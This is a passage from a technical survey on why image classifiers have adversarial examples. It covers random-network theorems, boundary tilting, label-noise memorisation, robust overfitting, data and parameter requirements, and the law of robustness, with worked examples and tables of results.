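The linear approximation seems to describe undefended networks well over short distances. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients closely predicted the damage from small attacks, and that penalising large gradients during training also helped against many-step attacks. The approximation describes defended networks less well, probably because training against a single step can cause gradient masking. So the linear account is at most part of the explanation for the images on which the best defences still fail.

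### Networks with random weights

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the network rather than to the data. Every network begins training with random weights, so researchers can test this idea on networks that have never seen any data. Since 2020, they have proved in a series of theorems that such networks already have adversarial examples.

The theorems consider a network with d inputs and a single score, whose sign is the label. A random network has no correct answers, so "adversarial" here means only that a small change flips the sign. If each input has a size of about 1, the whole input x has an L2 length ‖x‖ of about √d. The theorems typically show that, with high probability, a perturbation of length about

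‖x‖ / √d

is enough, up to a constant factor that depends on the network. With 3,072 inputs, this is 1.8% of the input's length. For a picture with colour values around 0.5, it comes to about 0.5, which happens to be the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, break the proof into three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

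1. The score at x is no larger than some constant a. It is a sum of many terms with random signs, which mostly cancel.
2. The gradient of the score at x has a length of at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

If the score is positive, moving the input a distance of 2a/C against the gradient makes the score negative. The gradient hardly changes over that distance, so the score falls at a rate of at least 2C/3. The total fall is at least 4a/3, which is more than the starting score of at most a. If a and C are both 1, the distance is 2, compared with an input length of about 55.

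Most of the difficulty is in proving the third fact, that the network is nearly linear around x. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) therefore present their version as a theoretical confirmation of the linear account in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. They also ran the attack on random networks. In networks with one hidden layer and more than about 50 inputs and 50 units, a single gradient step flipped the sign of the output for all 10,000 samples.

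### Which networks the theorems cover

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the earliest of these theorems in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, but it required every layer to be much narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues allowed wide layers, but only in two-layer networks whose width does not grow exponentially with d. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the result to any fixed depth in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. They also showed that some limit on depth is necessary, because a sufficiently deep random network can return almost the same score for every input, so that changing the input does not change the predicted class. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width by proving near-linearity only along the direction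 of the gradient, which is enough for the attack to work.

Those results apply to fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Image classifiers often use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) proved that adversarial perturbations also exist for random convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth. The proof uses concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces that a later section explains, and doesn't give a way to find the perturbation. The guaranteed distance can be larger than in the fully connected results, because d counts only the values at one position rather than all the values in the picture.

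Daniely and Mehalel reduced the distance for typical inputs to the input's length divided by the square root of the number of values in the input, and proved that one gradient step finds the perturbation with at least 95% probability. They assume a fixed depth and a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU but allows smoothed versions of it. The number of channels, meaning values per position, must not grow too much from layer to layer. It must also exceed a multiple of the logarithm of the number of positions, including at the input. A CIFAR-10 picture has three channels and 1,024 positions, and the natural logarithm of 1,024 is about 7, so an ordinary colour photograph probably does not meet this last condition.

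### From random weights to trained networks

Daniely and Schacham's theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, including ones for which some other classifier would be perfectly robust. So adversarial examples can exist without overfitting, a shortage of data or overlap between classes. A network is vulnerable by default, and training has to remove the vulnerability. Any of those three causes could still prevent training from doing so.

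The proof for random weights does not show how vulnerable a network remains after training. It requires a small score at x, but training raises the score of the correct class. Training can also change the gradient's length and how quickly its direction changes. Nor does the proof explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks with independent random weights have nearly perpendicular gradients, so a perturbation designed for one hardly changes the score of the other. Networks that share mistakes must have acquired something in common, presumably from their training data.

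Some theorems apply to trained networks, but only under narrow conditions. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) studies two-layer networks whose weights stay very close to their random starting values during training, which theorists call lazy training. It proves that one gradient step flips the label for at least 90% of inputs, and that even adversarial training cannot prevent this while the weights stay so close. The theorem applies to very large inputs. If d is the number of values in each input, the network's width must be at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24). When d is 3,072, the lower limit is about 230 million units, while exp(d^0.24) is below 1,000, so no width qualifies unless the constant is enormous. In the paper's experiments, robust accuracy rose when the weights could move further from their starting values.

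Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, likewise found that lazy training can worsen robustness when the random starting weights have the wrong scale. They assumed unlimited training data, so a shortage of examples cannot be the reason. Montanari and Wu mention another theorem, by Vardi and colleagues, about two-layer networks trained until they fit their data perfectly. It applies when there are at most √d training examples, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images that limit is 55 examples, while the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000.

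Experiments suggest that trained networks keep some of the vulnerability they had before training. Daniely and Schacham trained small networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, after scaling the images so that ‖x‖/√d equals 1. For most images, they found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units, not far from the scale predicted for random weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the gradients of trained networks differed markedly between training and test images. They suggest that outside the training set, networks may tend to return to their pre-training gradient behaviour.

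## Overfitting as an explanation

If a network's gradients differ markedly between training and test images, the network has learned something about its training images that does not carry over to new ones. This is overfitting in the broad sense. Its usual sign is a low error rate on the training set and a higher one on the test set.

Researchers have connected overfitting with adversarial examples in three ways, and evidence for one often does not support the others. Two are proposed causes of adversarial examples in ordinary networks. In boundary tilting, the decision boundary leans until it passes close to nearly every image. In label-noise memorisation, a network learns the wrong labels in its training set along with the right ones. The third, robust overfitting, occurs in adversarial training, the main defence, when a network trained for too long loses robustness on test images.

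### How a boundary tilts

Tanay and Griffin observe that natural images fill only a thin part of input space. Training constrains how the boundary separates images only within that part, so outside it the boundary can run at almost any angle.

Suppose that two numbers, u and v, describe each picture. For cats u lies between −1.5 and −0.5, and for dogs between 0.5 and 1.5. In both classes v hardly varies and always lies between −0.001 and 0.001. Now compare two classifiers that answer "dog" when their score is positive:

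- upright: s = u
- tilted: s = u + 100v

In natural pictures, 100v stays between −0.1 and 0.1, while u is at least 0.5 away from zero, so both classifiers label every natural picture correctly. But the average dog, at u = 1 and v = 0, is 1 away from the upright boundary and only 0.01 away from the tilted one. Lowering v by 0.01 brings the tilted classifier's score to 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0. An ordinary test set would never reveal this problem, because the altered picture's v is ten times larger in size than that of any natural picture.

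In two dimensions, a random step a little longer than 0.01 would often cross the tilted boundary too. But in thousands of dimensions, a random step moves very little in any one direction, which fits the finding that random noise rarely fools a network.

Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt against the nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the training images of each class and gives a new image the label of the closer average. Its boundary lies halfway between the two averages, at right angles to the line joining them. The deviation angle α is the angle between this classifier's weights and those of the classifier under study. If the averages are a distance D apart and the boundary passes through their midpoint, each average lies

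(D/2) × cos α

from the boundary. In the example D/2 is 1 and the tilted classifier has α ≈ 89.4°, which gives the distance of 0.01.

A large tilt of the boundary can change few labels. If normally distributed data vary 1,000 times as much in one direction as in another, increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes the labels of only 0.2% of the points, but it cuts the distance from the class averages to the boundary to about a sixth.

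### Regularisation and its limits

A classifier can fit odd training images by using directions in which the data barely vary. The usual remedy for this overfitting is regularisation, which penalises large weights so that training leaves a few images misclassified instead of bending the boundary around them.

To test this, Tanay and Griffin returned to their linear problem that had no adversarial examples, in which half of each image is black in one class and white in the other. They replaced 5% of the images in each class with pure noise. Nobody can tell which class a noise image came from, so the lowest achievable error is 2.5%. With regularisation, the linear classifier had a training error of 2.2% and a deviation angle of about 3°. Without it, the classifier fitted every training image, including the noise, and the angle rose to about 87°. The perturbations that fooled it were barely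 visible and looked like noise, much like the change to the panda. Overfitting can therefore make a linear classifier vulnerable to this type of adversarial example.

Handwritten 3s and 7s gave a similar result. As regularisation weakened over seven settings, the deviation angle rose from about 4° to 83°. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. Beyond that point, as regularisation weakened further, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the classifier relied increasingly on directions in which the digits hardly vary.

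Another experiment on the same digits makes the link with overfitting less clear. Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel to vary equally across the training set, a routine step, and then chose the regularisation that gave the best accuracy. Test error was 1.2%, slightly better than without rescaling, but the deviation angle was about 86°. Rescaling had magnified pixels near the edge of the image that almost never change, so even modest weights on them tilted the boundary sharply in the original pixel space. A more thorough rescaling, which equalises every independent direction of variation, gave a test error of 1.5% and an angle of 90°. Perturbations of length about 10⁻¹⁸ then changed the label, although random ones did too.

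These classifiers did well on new digits, so they had not overfitted in the usual sense. A boundary can tilt because of how a classifier represents its input, and a penalty on the weights prevents that only if the weights apply directly to pixels. In a deep network, only the first layer's weights do. Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks have a curved version of tilting caused by overfitting. Their evidence is that the perturbations look alike, rather than a measurement of a deep network's boundary.

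### Memorised label noise

Public datasets contain some wrong labels, and large networks usually fit them all. Researchers call this benign overfitting because it often barely reduces accuracy on test images. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) showed in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that it can seriously reduce robustness.

Their main theorem concerns data that form tight clusters. Suppose each cluster fits inside a ball of radius ρ and all its images belong to one class. If the training set contains one mislabelled image in the ball, a network that fits this image gives a wrong answer there. Any two points in the ball are at most 2ρ apart, so an attacker can turn any image in the cluster into the mislabelled one with a change of at most 2ρ. Clean accuracy can remain perfect, because the network may be wrong only at that single point.

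The theorem also gives the number of training examples at which this is likely to happen. With k equally common clusters and a share η of wrong labels, every cluster contains a mislabelled example with probability at least 1 − q once the training set has

(k/η) × ln(k/q)

examples. For 100 clusters, 1% wrong labels and q = 0.05, that is about 76,000. The result holds for any classifier that fits the training set perfectly, whatever its design. Collecting more data with the same error rate makes matters worse, because it brings in more wrong labels to memorise.

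The theorem probably does not apply directly to CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues found that its training images from different classes lie several times the usual perturbation budget apart, so an attacker limited to that budget cannot turn one into another. Memorised labels would matter at this budget only if the network extended each wrong label well beyond the image it memorised.

Experiments suggest that networks do something of this kind, at least on easy data with larger budgets. Sanyal and colleagues took one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, made 4,000 noisy copies and flipped some of the labels. When the copies were nearly identical, the network could not memorise the flipped labels, and it stayed accurate and robust. With noisier copies it fitted every label, and for a range of flip rates its clean error stayed near zero while its error under attack rose considerably. The adversarial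 examples lay close to mislabelled training images in the network's internal representation. Adversarial examples were much rarer early in training, when the network had learned the correct labels but not yet the wrong ones. As label noise increased on the full MNIST set, error under attack rose much faster than clean error.

Adversarial training prevents some of this memorisation. When Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, an ordinary network fitted all of them. An adversarially trained network got 997 training images wrong, and 994 of these had random labels. About a tenth of the 9,000 random labels would have been correct by chance, so the adversarially trained network still learned roughly 7,000 wrong labels.

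The same resistance may explain part of the loss in clean accuracy. An unusual cat surrounded by dogs looks much like a dog that someone mislabelled as a cat, and adversarial training tends to ignore both. An ordinary network memorises the unusual cat and recognises similar ones in the test set. Sanyal and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing L2 budgets:

| Clean accuracy on | No perturbations | Budget 0.25 | Budget 1.0 |
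|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 99.98% | 97.23% | 86.03% |
| Test images | 95.25% | 92.77% | 81.62% |

Accuracy fell by about 14 points on both training and test images from the first column to the last. The drop in clean accuracy therefore comes mostly from fitting the training set less well, which is the opposite of overfitting.

Sanyal and colleagues do not think correcting the labels would make networks robust. They found that ordinary networks are far more vulnerable than memorising wrong labels alone would explain.

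### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Practitioners usually train an ordinary network for as long as is practical, because its test error tends to keep falling or level off. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training can instead reduce robust accuracy on test images. They trained a CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. This accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the training schedule first reduced the size of the weight updates. It then fell to 48.6%, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

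The same thing happened on other datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers:

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Robust accuracy, peak | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, at peak | Clean accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
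| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On every dataset except ImageNet, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so monitoring clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the drop. The robust accuracy figures come from projected gradient descent with ten steps or fewer, and a stronger attack would give lower figures.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means using the version of the network from the point in training when it was most robust. Rice and colleagues chose that point by measuring robust accuracy on 1,000 images set aside from the training data, so that they didn't have to use the test set. For a smaller CIFAR-10 network, this gave a robust accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% at the true peak.

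Rice and colleagues also concluded that early stopping could reproduce virtually all recent gains over plain adversarial training. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6%, but this came from a network saved early. When they ran TRADES to the end of training, it reached only 49.4%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping matched the published figure.

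They then tried common remedies for overfitting on the smaller network, with the best setting they could find for each.

| Remedy | Robust accuracy, peak | Robust accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Penalty on the size of the weights (L1) | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Penalty on the squared weights (L2) | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout: hide part of each image | 53.3% | 51.2% |
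| Mixup: blend pairs of images and their labels | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images, labelled by a classifier | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Weight penalties and altered images either failed to prevent much of the decline or constrained the network so strongly that it became less robust overall. Only the extra images substantially raised peak robustness, so the next section covers how many examples robust learning needs.

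Rice and colleagues found that at every network width they tried, robustness was lower at the end of training than at its peak, but their widest networks were still the most robust. Unlike in textbook overfitting, then, network size does not explain the decline.

Robust overfitting also differs from catastrophic overfitting, a failure of training with one-step attacks. In catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to resist only the one-step attack, and its accuracy under many-step attacks suddenly drops to nearly zero, even on training images. In robust overfitting, the network resists the attack on its training images but fails against the same attack on new ones.

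### Why robustness falls late in training

*Does Order Matter* (2026) lists several proposed explanations for this decline, based on training dynamics, stability and the complexity of the function a network has to represent, but still calls robust generalisation a persistent challenge. Two recent explanations lead to testable predictions.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, attribute the decline to the loss of features that several classes share. For example, both automobiles and trucks have wheels. Wheels help a network tell an automobile from a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck". Early in training, using wheels reduces the loss because they rule out most other classes. Later, the remaining loss comes largely from the "truck" score. Because the picture is labelled only as an automobile, the network reduces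 the loss further by ignoring wheels. It then relies on fewer features, such as the shape of the roof, which makes it easier to attack.

To measure this, they calculated how much each internal feature contributes to each class's score on attacked images, and added up the similarities between classes. This total rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 when robust accuracy peaked, then fell to 9.0 by the end. Robust accuracy at the same points was 36.9%, 47.8% and 42.5%. The network was more robust at the end than at epoch 10 despite using fewer shared features, so shared features cannot be the only influence on robustness. Still, the total fell only slightly when the training budget was 2/255, which causes little robust overfitting, and it did not fall comparably in ordinary training.

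Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, blame a set of hard training images. They trained 60 networks of one design with six methods, and tested each at its peak on attacked versions of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. All 60 networks failed on the same 5,217 images. In a larger design, the number was 1,559. They explain the decline as follows:

1. The network learns patterns that work for most images, and the loss on those images becomes small.
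2. Most of the remaining loss comes from hard images, whose useful patterns the network cannot represent.
3. Training reduces this loss by memorising random details of each hard image.
4. An attacker adds such details to a test image, where they outweigh the pattern that the network had learned correctly.

Lee and Chung proved that in a simplified two-layer network, a small number of hard images keeps the error under attack on new images near 50% or above. Without hard images, that error approaches zero. The proof requires the number of input values per image to be at least roughly the square of the number of training examples. For 50,000 training images, that would be 2.5 billion values, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072, so the evidence for this explanation has to come mostly from experiments.

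In one experiment, researchers shuffled the labels of the hard images. The network still learned to resist attacks on nearly all of them, and its robust accuracy on test images declined just as it had with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of easy images did much more damage. Correct labels on the hard images helped no more than shuffled ones, which is good evidence that the network learns little of general use from those images late in training.

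The decline in accuracy under attack hardly changes the labels the network gives to unaltered images. Lee and Chung looked at test images that the network classified correctly under attack when that accuracy peaked, but not at the end of training. The final network still labelled more than 95% of them correctly without an attack, but almost none under an attack with the full budget. Late training had shrunk their margin, the distance from the image to the boundary, but left nearly all of them on the correct side.

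Both accounts predict that softer labels should help, for example "80% automobile, 20% truck" instead of "automobile". One source of soft labels is distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher network's probabilities. Wei and colleagues found that distillation preserved shared features and reduced the decline. Lee and Chung compared two teachers across five distillation methods. Students lost an average of 7.2 points of robust accuracy after their peak when the teacher's predictions on the hard images were confident, but only 0.5 when they were unsure. The confident teacher was more robust, at 66.1% under AutoAttack against 57.7%, so copying the better network made the students worse. The two accounts may describe parts of the same process, since a network can drop shared features and memorise details at the same time.

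### Testing overfitting as a general cause

Undefended networks label most new images correctly, so they are not overfitted in the ordinary sense. They may still be overfitted in a wider sense that includes tilted boundaries and memorised labels, both of which can leave accuracy on clean images almost unchanged. Test accuracy cannot show whether a network has overfitted in this wider sense, so that claim needs separate evidence.

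Transfer is harder to explain by overfitting. In Szegedy and colleagues' test, perturbations made for a network trained on one half of MNIST often fooled a second network trained on the other half. A mislabelled image in one half does not appear in the other, so the second network cannot have memorised it. Boundary tilting explains transfer somewhat better, because the same directions have low variance in both halves. But if chance features of the sample determine which way each boundary tilts, a perturbation that pushes an image towards one boundary should be about as likely to push it away from the other. Frequent transfer suggests that the networks learned something the two halves have in common.

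Standard remedies for overfitting also help less than expected. Goodfellow and colleagues found that voting among twelve networks gave little protection, although voting usually cancels out errors specific to individual training runs. In Rice and colleagues' tests, weight penalties did not stop robust overfitting. Networks with random weights also have adversarial examples, so not all adversarial examples depend on a training set.

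Overfitting does explain some of the failures of defended networks, and Lee and Chung's figures give an idea of how many. They compared a small adversarially trained network at its peak with the same network at the end of training, and sorted the CIFAR-10 test images by how it handled them under attack:

| Result under attack | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| Correct at the peak and at the end | 34.4% |
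| Correct at the peak, wrong at the end | 10.2% |
| Wrong at the peak, correct at the end | 3.3% |
| Wrong at both | 52.1% |

Early stopping can recover the 10.2%, but it does not help with the 52.1% that the network failed on at both points. Larger networks would fail on fewer images, though the best still fail on about a quarter.

Some of those remaining failures may be due to ordinary overfitting. Even the students of the unsure teacher, whose robustness hardly declined after its peak, were on average 28 percentage points more robust on training images than on test images. More training data might close this gap, but stopping training earlier cannot, because the gap already exists at the peak.

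## How much data and model size robustness needs

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network that classified nearly all CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one. They suggested that the 50,000 training images may be enough to learn the ten classes but too few to learn them robustly.

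### Why an attacker raises the number of examples

Schmidt and colleagues studied the question in a model with two classes, whose centres are θ and −θ. Each example has a label y, chosen at random from +1 and −1, and an input x, which is a list of d numbers. The input equals yθ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in every number. They assume that θ has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size, and that σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). When d is large, the noise in any one number can therefore be much larger than the signal.

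The learner multiplies each of n training examples by its label, averages the results, and uses the average w as the weights of a linear classifier. With n = 1, the weights are the single training example, negated if its label is −1.

Suppose that d is 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 picture, that every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and that σ is half of d^(1/4), or about 3.7. The attacker may change every number by ε = 0.5, which is half the size of the signal. The errors then work out as follows:

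| Training examples | Typical error in each weight | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | about 0.01% | about 98% |
| 4 | 1.9 | practically 0 | about 14% |
| 14 | 1.0 | practically 0 | below 0.001% |

With one example, the weights are mostly noise. Their average absolute size is about 3.1, although the right value is 1. On an unaltered input, the errors in the 3,072 weights have random signs and mostly cancel, so the score averages 3,072 towards the correct class, with a standard deviation of about 800. The attacker's changes all add up, as in the earlier arithmetic for linear scores, and lower the score by 0.5 × 3.1 × 3,072 ≈ 4,700, which is more than its original average. Extra examples are needed to make each weight accurate, which clean accuracy does not require.

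The same arithmetic shows how the number grows. When noise dominates, the average absolute weight is about 0.8σ/√n, so the attack lowers the score by about 0.8εdσ/√n. This has to stay below d, which requires

n > 0.64 ε²σ².

Since σ² can grow as fast as √d, the number of examples grows as ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a number of this order is enough for ε up to ¼, and that one example is enough if ε is below ¼d^(−1/4).

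They also proved that no other learning algorithm can do much better. If θ is random and n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, the expected error under attack is almost 50%, the same as giving every input the same label. The best estimate of θ from n examples is a list of numbers of typical size √(n/(σ² + n)). If n is small, all of these are below ε, so the attacker can subtract the estimate from every input of one class and add it to every input of the other. The training data then doesn't help to tell the two classes apart. The same shift defeats every classifier trained on those examples, whatever its design, which is one possible reason why adversarial examples transfer. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) reports that later work extended the √d gap to other norms.

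The theorem shows that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning, even when a simple robust classifier exists. It does not predict how many photographs a network needs. For a CIFAR-10 picture, √d is only 55, and the theorem's model defines ε relative to the class signal, so a budget of 8/255 has no direct equivalent in it.

The number of extra examples that robustness requires depends on the data. In a second model of the data, every number in the input is +1 or −1, and each class has a typical pattern from which individual numbers often deviate. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, and it needs only one example to be robust. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and such a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of digits that Schmidt and colleagues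 needed for robust training. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour values are spread over the whole range.

### A case that needs exponentially many examples

The gap can be far larger than √d. Prach and Lampert built problems on which every learner does little better than guessing under attack. In these problems, all but one of an input's values are +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of them. The remaining value is tiny and has the same sign as the label, so an ordinary classifier can predict the label perfectly from that value alone. An attacker can set it to zero, so a robust classifier has to use the rule instead, which it can learn only for combinations that appeared in training.

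For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 23 values, which gives 2²² ≈ 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and guessing on the rest gives an average robust accuracy of at most 50.6%. Photographs are presumably easier to classify robustly, because similar pictures tend to have the same label, but how much easier has to be measured by experiment.

### What more data does on real images

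Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on parts of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On all three, the networks needed significantly more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it on clean images. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

Prach and Lampert measured the effect with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose scores change by at most the L2 length of the change to the image. If the correct class leads every other class by more than √2 × ε, no perturbation of length ε can change the label, so a single run of the network is enough to certify the prediction. They used an ε of 36/255, or about 0.14, which is less than a third of the usual L2 budget. When they shrank the training set, they increased the number of passes through it by the same factor to keep total computation constant.

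Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified robust accuracy by about five percentage points, up to about 62% on the full set. Training longer on the same images helped much less, and the benefit levelled off. The network's design also mattered surprisingly little. After long training, a plain fully connected network did about as well as a convolutional one, although convolutional networks are usually much better at recognising images.

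Prach and Lampert offer a tentative explanation for the steady gain per doubling. If a prediction depends mainly on the few training images most similar to the test image, a new image helps only when it is closer than those. The chance of that falls as 1/n, where n is the number of training images, and summing 1/n over the added images gives a total gain proportional to the logarithm of n. The same reasoning shows that progress could be slow. From the distances between CIFAR-10 images, they estimated that the data behave as if they had about 28 dimensions. In that case, the training set would need at least 10³¹ images for a new picture to have a training image within an L2 distance of about 1.

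They also argue that network size is not the current obstacle. After 3,000 passes over the CIFAR-10 training set without random crops or flips, their networks fitted it robustly. The fully connected network was certifiably right on almost every training image even for perturbations of length 1, about seven times the budget in the other tests, but it did far worse on test images at every perturbation size. They could not blame the constraints that make a network 1-Lipschitz either, because a single architecture reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy depending only on the training loss, although no setting gave both.

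This is good evidence that these networks can fit their training data but fail to generalise. Prach and Lampert add that it shows the networks have enough capacity to fit 50,000 images, and that a training set many times larger would need larger networks. Extra capacity may also help networks that can already fit their training data. Rice and colleagues found that wider adversarially trained networks were more robust on test images even with the same training set.

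More data will not necessarily restore the clean accuracy lost to robust training. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in both of Schmidt and colleagues' models, additional examples can widen the gap in clean error between a robust classifier and an ordinary one before narrowing it.

### The law of robustness

A network needs roughly as many parameters as training examples to fit arbitrary labels. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting the labels smoothly takes about d times as many parameters, where d is the dimension of the input.

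Their measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. If the output is 1 for a dog and L is 5, an attacker has to move the image by at least 0.2 to bring the output down to 0. The law states that a function with p parameters that fits n noisy examples more closely than the noise would allow on new data must have

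L ≥ roughly √(nd/p).

For L to be around 1, p has to be around n × d. The proof assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that a smooth function of a random input is nearly always close to its average. More exactly, it differs from the average by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take one function and fix it before seeing any data. Because its output is nearly constant, it has a chance of only about exp(−d/L²) of matching a random label that differs from its usual value.
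2. Many of the n examples have such labels, so the chance of matching them all is about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A network with p parameters can represent about e^p noticeably different functions, if one ignores logarithmic factors.
4. One of these functions is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

About n × d parameters are also enough. A model can store every training image with its label, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and its output can change smoothly to the correct value around each stored image.

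### Applying the law to CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so n × d is about 154 million. But photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have colour values, and Bubeck and Sellke expect the relevant dimension to be a smaller, effective one. The table uses both the full dimension and Prach and Lampert's estimate of the effective dimension, 28, for three networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained or compared.

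| Parameters | √(nd/p) with d = 3,072 | √(nd/p) with d = 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 5.1 | 0.48 |
| 79 million | 1.4 | 0.13 |
| 267 million | 0.76 | 0.07 |

The largest of these networks has more than enough parameters by either count, yet attacks still defeated it on about 29% of test images. With the smaller dimension, even the 6-million-parameter network has enough. The best CIFAR-10 defences therefore cannot be failing mainly because their networks have too few parameters to fit the original training set smoothly.

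These figures show only orders of magnitude. The law scales inputs to a length of about 1, and on that scale the usual L2 budget is about 0.02 for a typical picture. A classifier with L = 5 could still easily resist a change of that size. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit constants that divides the bound by 512, which would make every entry in the table less than 0.01.

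Bubeck and Sellke also compared their law with results on MNIST and ImageNet, but called these comparisons highly speculative. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. If MNIST's effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law predicts that robustness needs 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet it predicts 10 to 100 billion, while robust networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke raised the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not exist yet because networks were too small.

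### What the law leaves open

Meeting the law's condition is necessary for robustness but does not guarantee it. Peter cites work showing that one simple kind of network, whose internal features are random and fixed, stays non-robust however many parameters it has.

The law also depends on noise in the labels. Without noise, a small network could in principle be both smooth and perfectly accurate. Nor does the law apply if training stops before the network fits the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke cite Rice and colleagues' success with early stopping as support. The theorem also assumes moderately sized weights and squared error, and it measures smoothness in the L2 norm over the whole input space. It does not cover attacks that make small L∞ changes to real images, though Bubeck and Sellke believe that a similar law holds there.

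Later work has weakened some of these assumptions. Peter proved the same bound for less tightly concentrated inputs, provided that a complexity measure somewhat larger than the parameter count is at most 61 times the number of examples. For CIFAR-10, the limit is about 3 million. Modern networks far exceed it, and the proof guarantees only a much weaker bound for them. Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped the concentration assumption and proved that L must grow at least as n^(1/d). With n = 50,000 pictures of d = 3,072 values each, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so the bound hardly grows with the size of the training set.

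The most important omission is that the law concerns the fit to training examples, whereas robust accuracy concerns new ones. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection a "fantastic open problem", and *Does Order Matter* takes it up. Let σ² now stand for the noise in the labels, R for the average squared error on unaltered training examples, and ρ for the largest L2 perturbation. An attack can change the output by at most Lρ, so the training error under attack is at most (√R + Lρ)². On new examples, no function can have an average error below σ². The gap between training and test error under attack is therefore at least

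σ² − (√R + Lρ)².

If σ² is 0.25, R is 0.04 and Lρ is 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.3² = 0.16, so fitting the noise smoothly forces a robust generalisation gap. But the formula gives a larger minimum gap, 0.21, when there is no attack (ρ = 0), so it does not explain why networks generalise so much worse under attack. It also does not include the number of parameters, and adding that would require a further assumption such as isoperimetry. Measurements are still needed to tell whether a larger network will be more robust on new images.

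### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained eight networks of one family, WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters. The training images came from diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. They made seven synthetic datasets of different quality and trained on 5 to 100 million images at a time, showing each image to the network about once. To the results they fitted the formula

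loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. E is the part of the loss that neither a larger network nor more images can remove. The fitted E was lower for better synthetic images.

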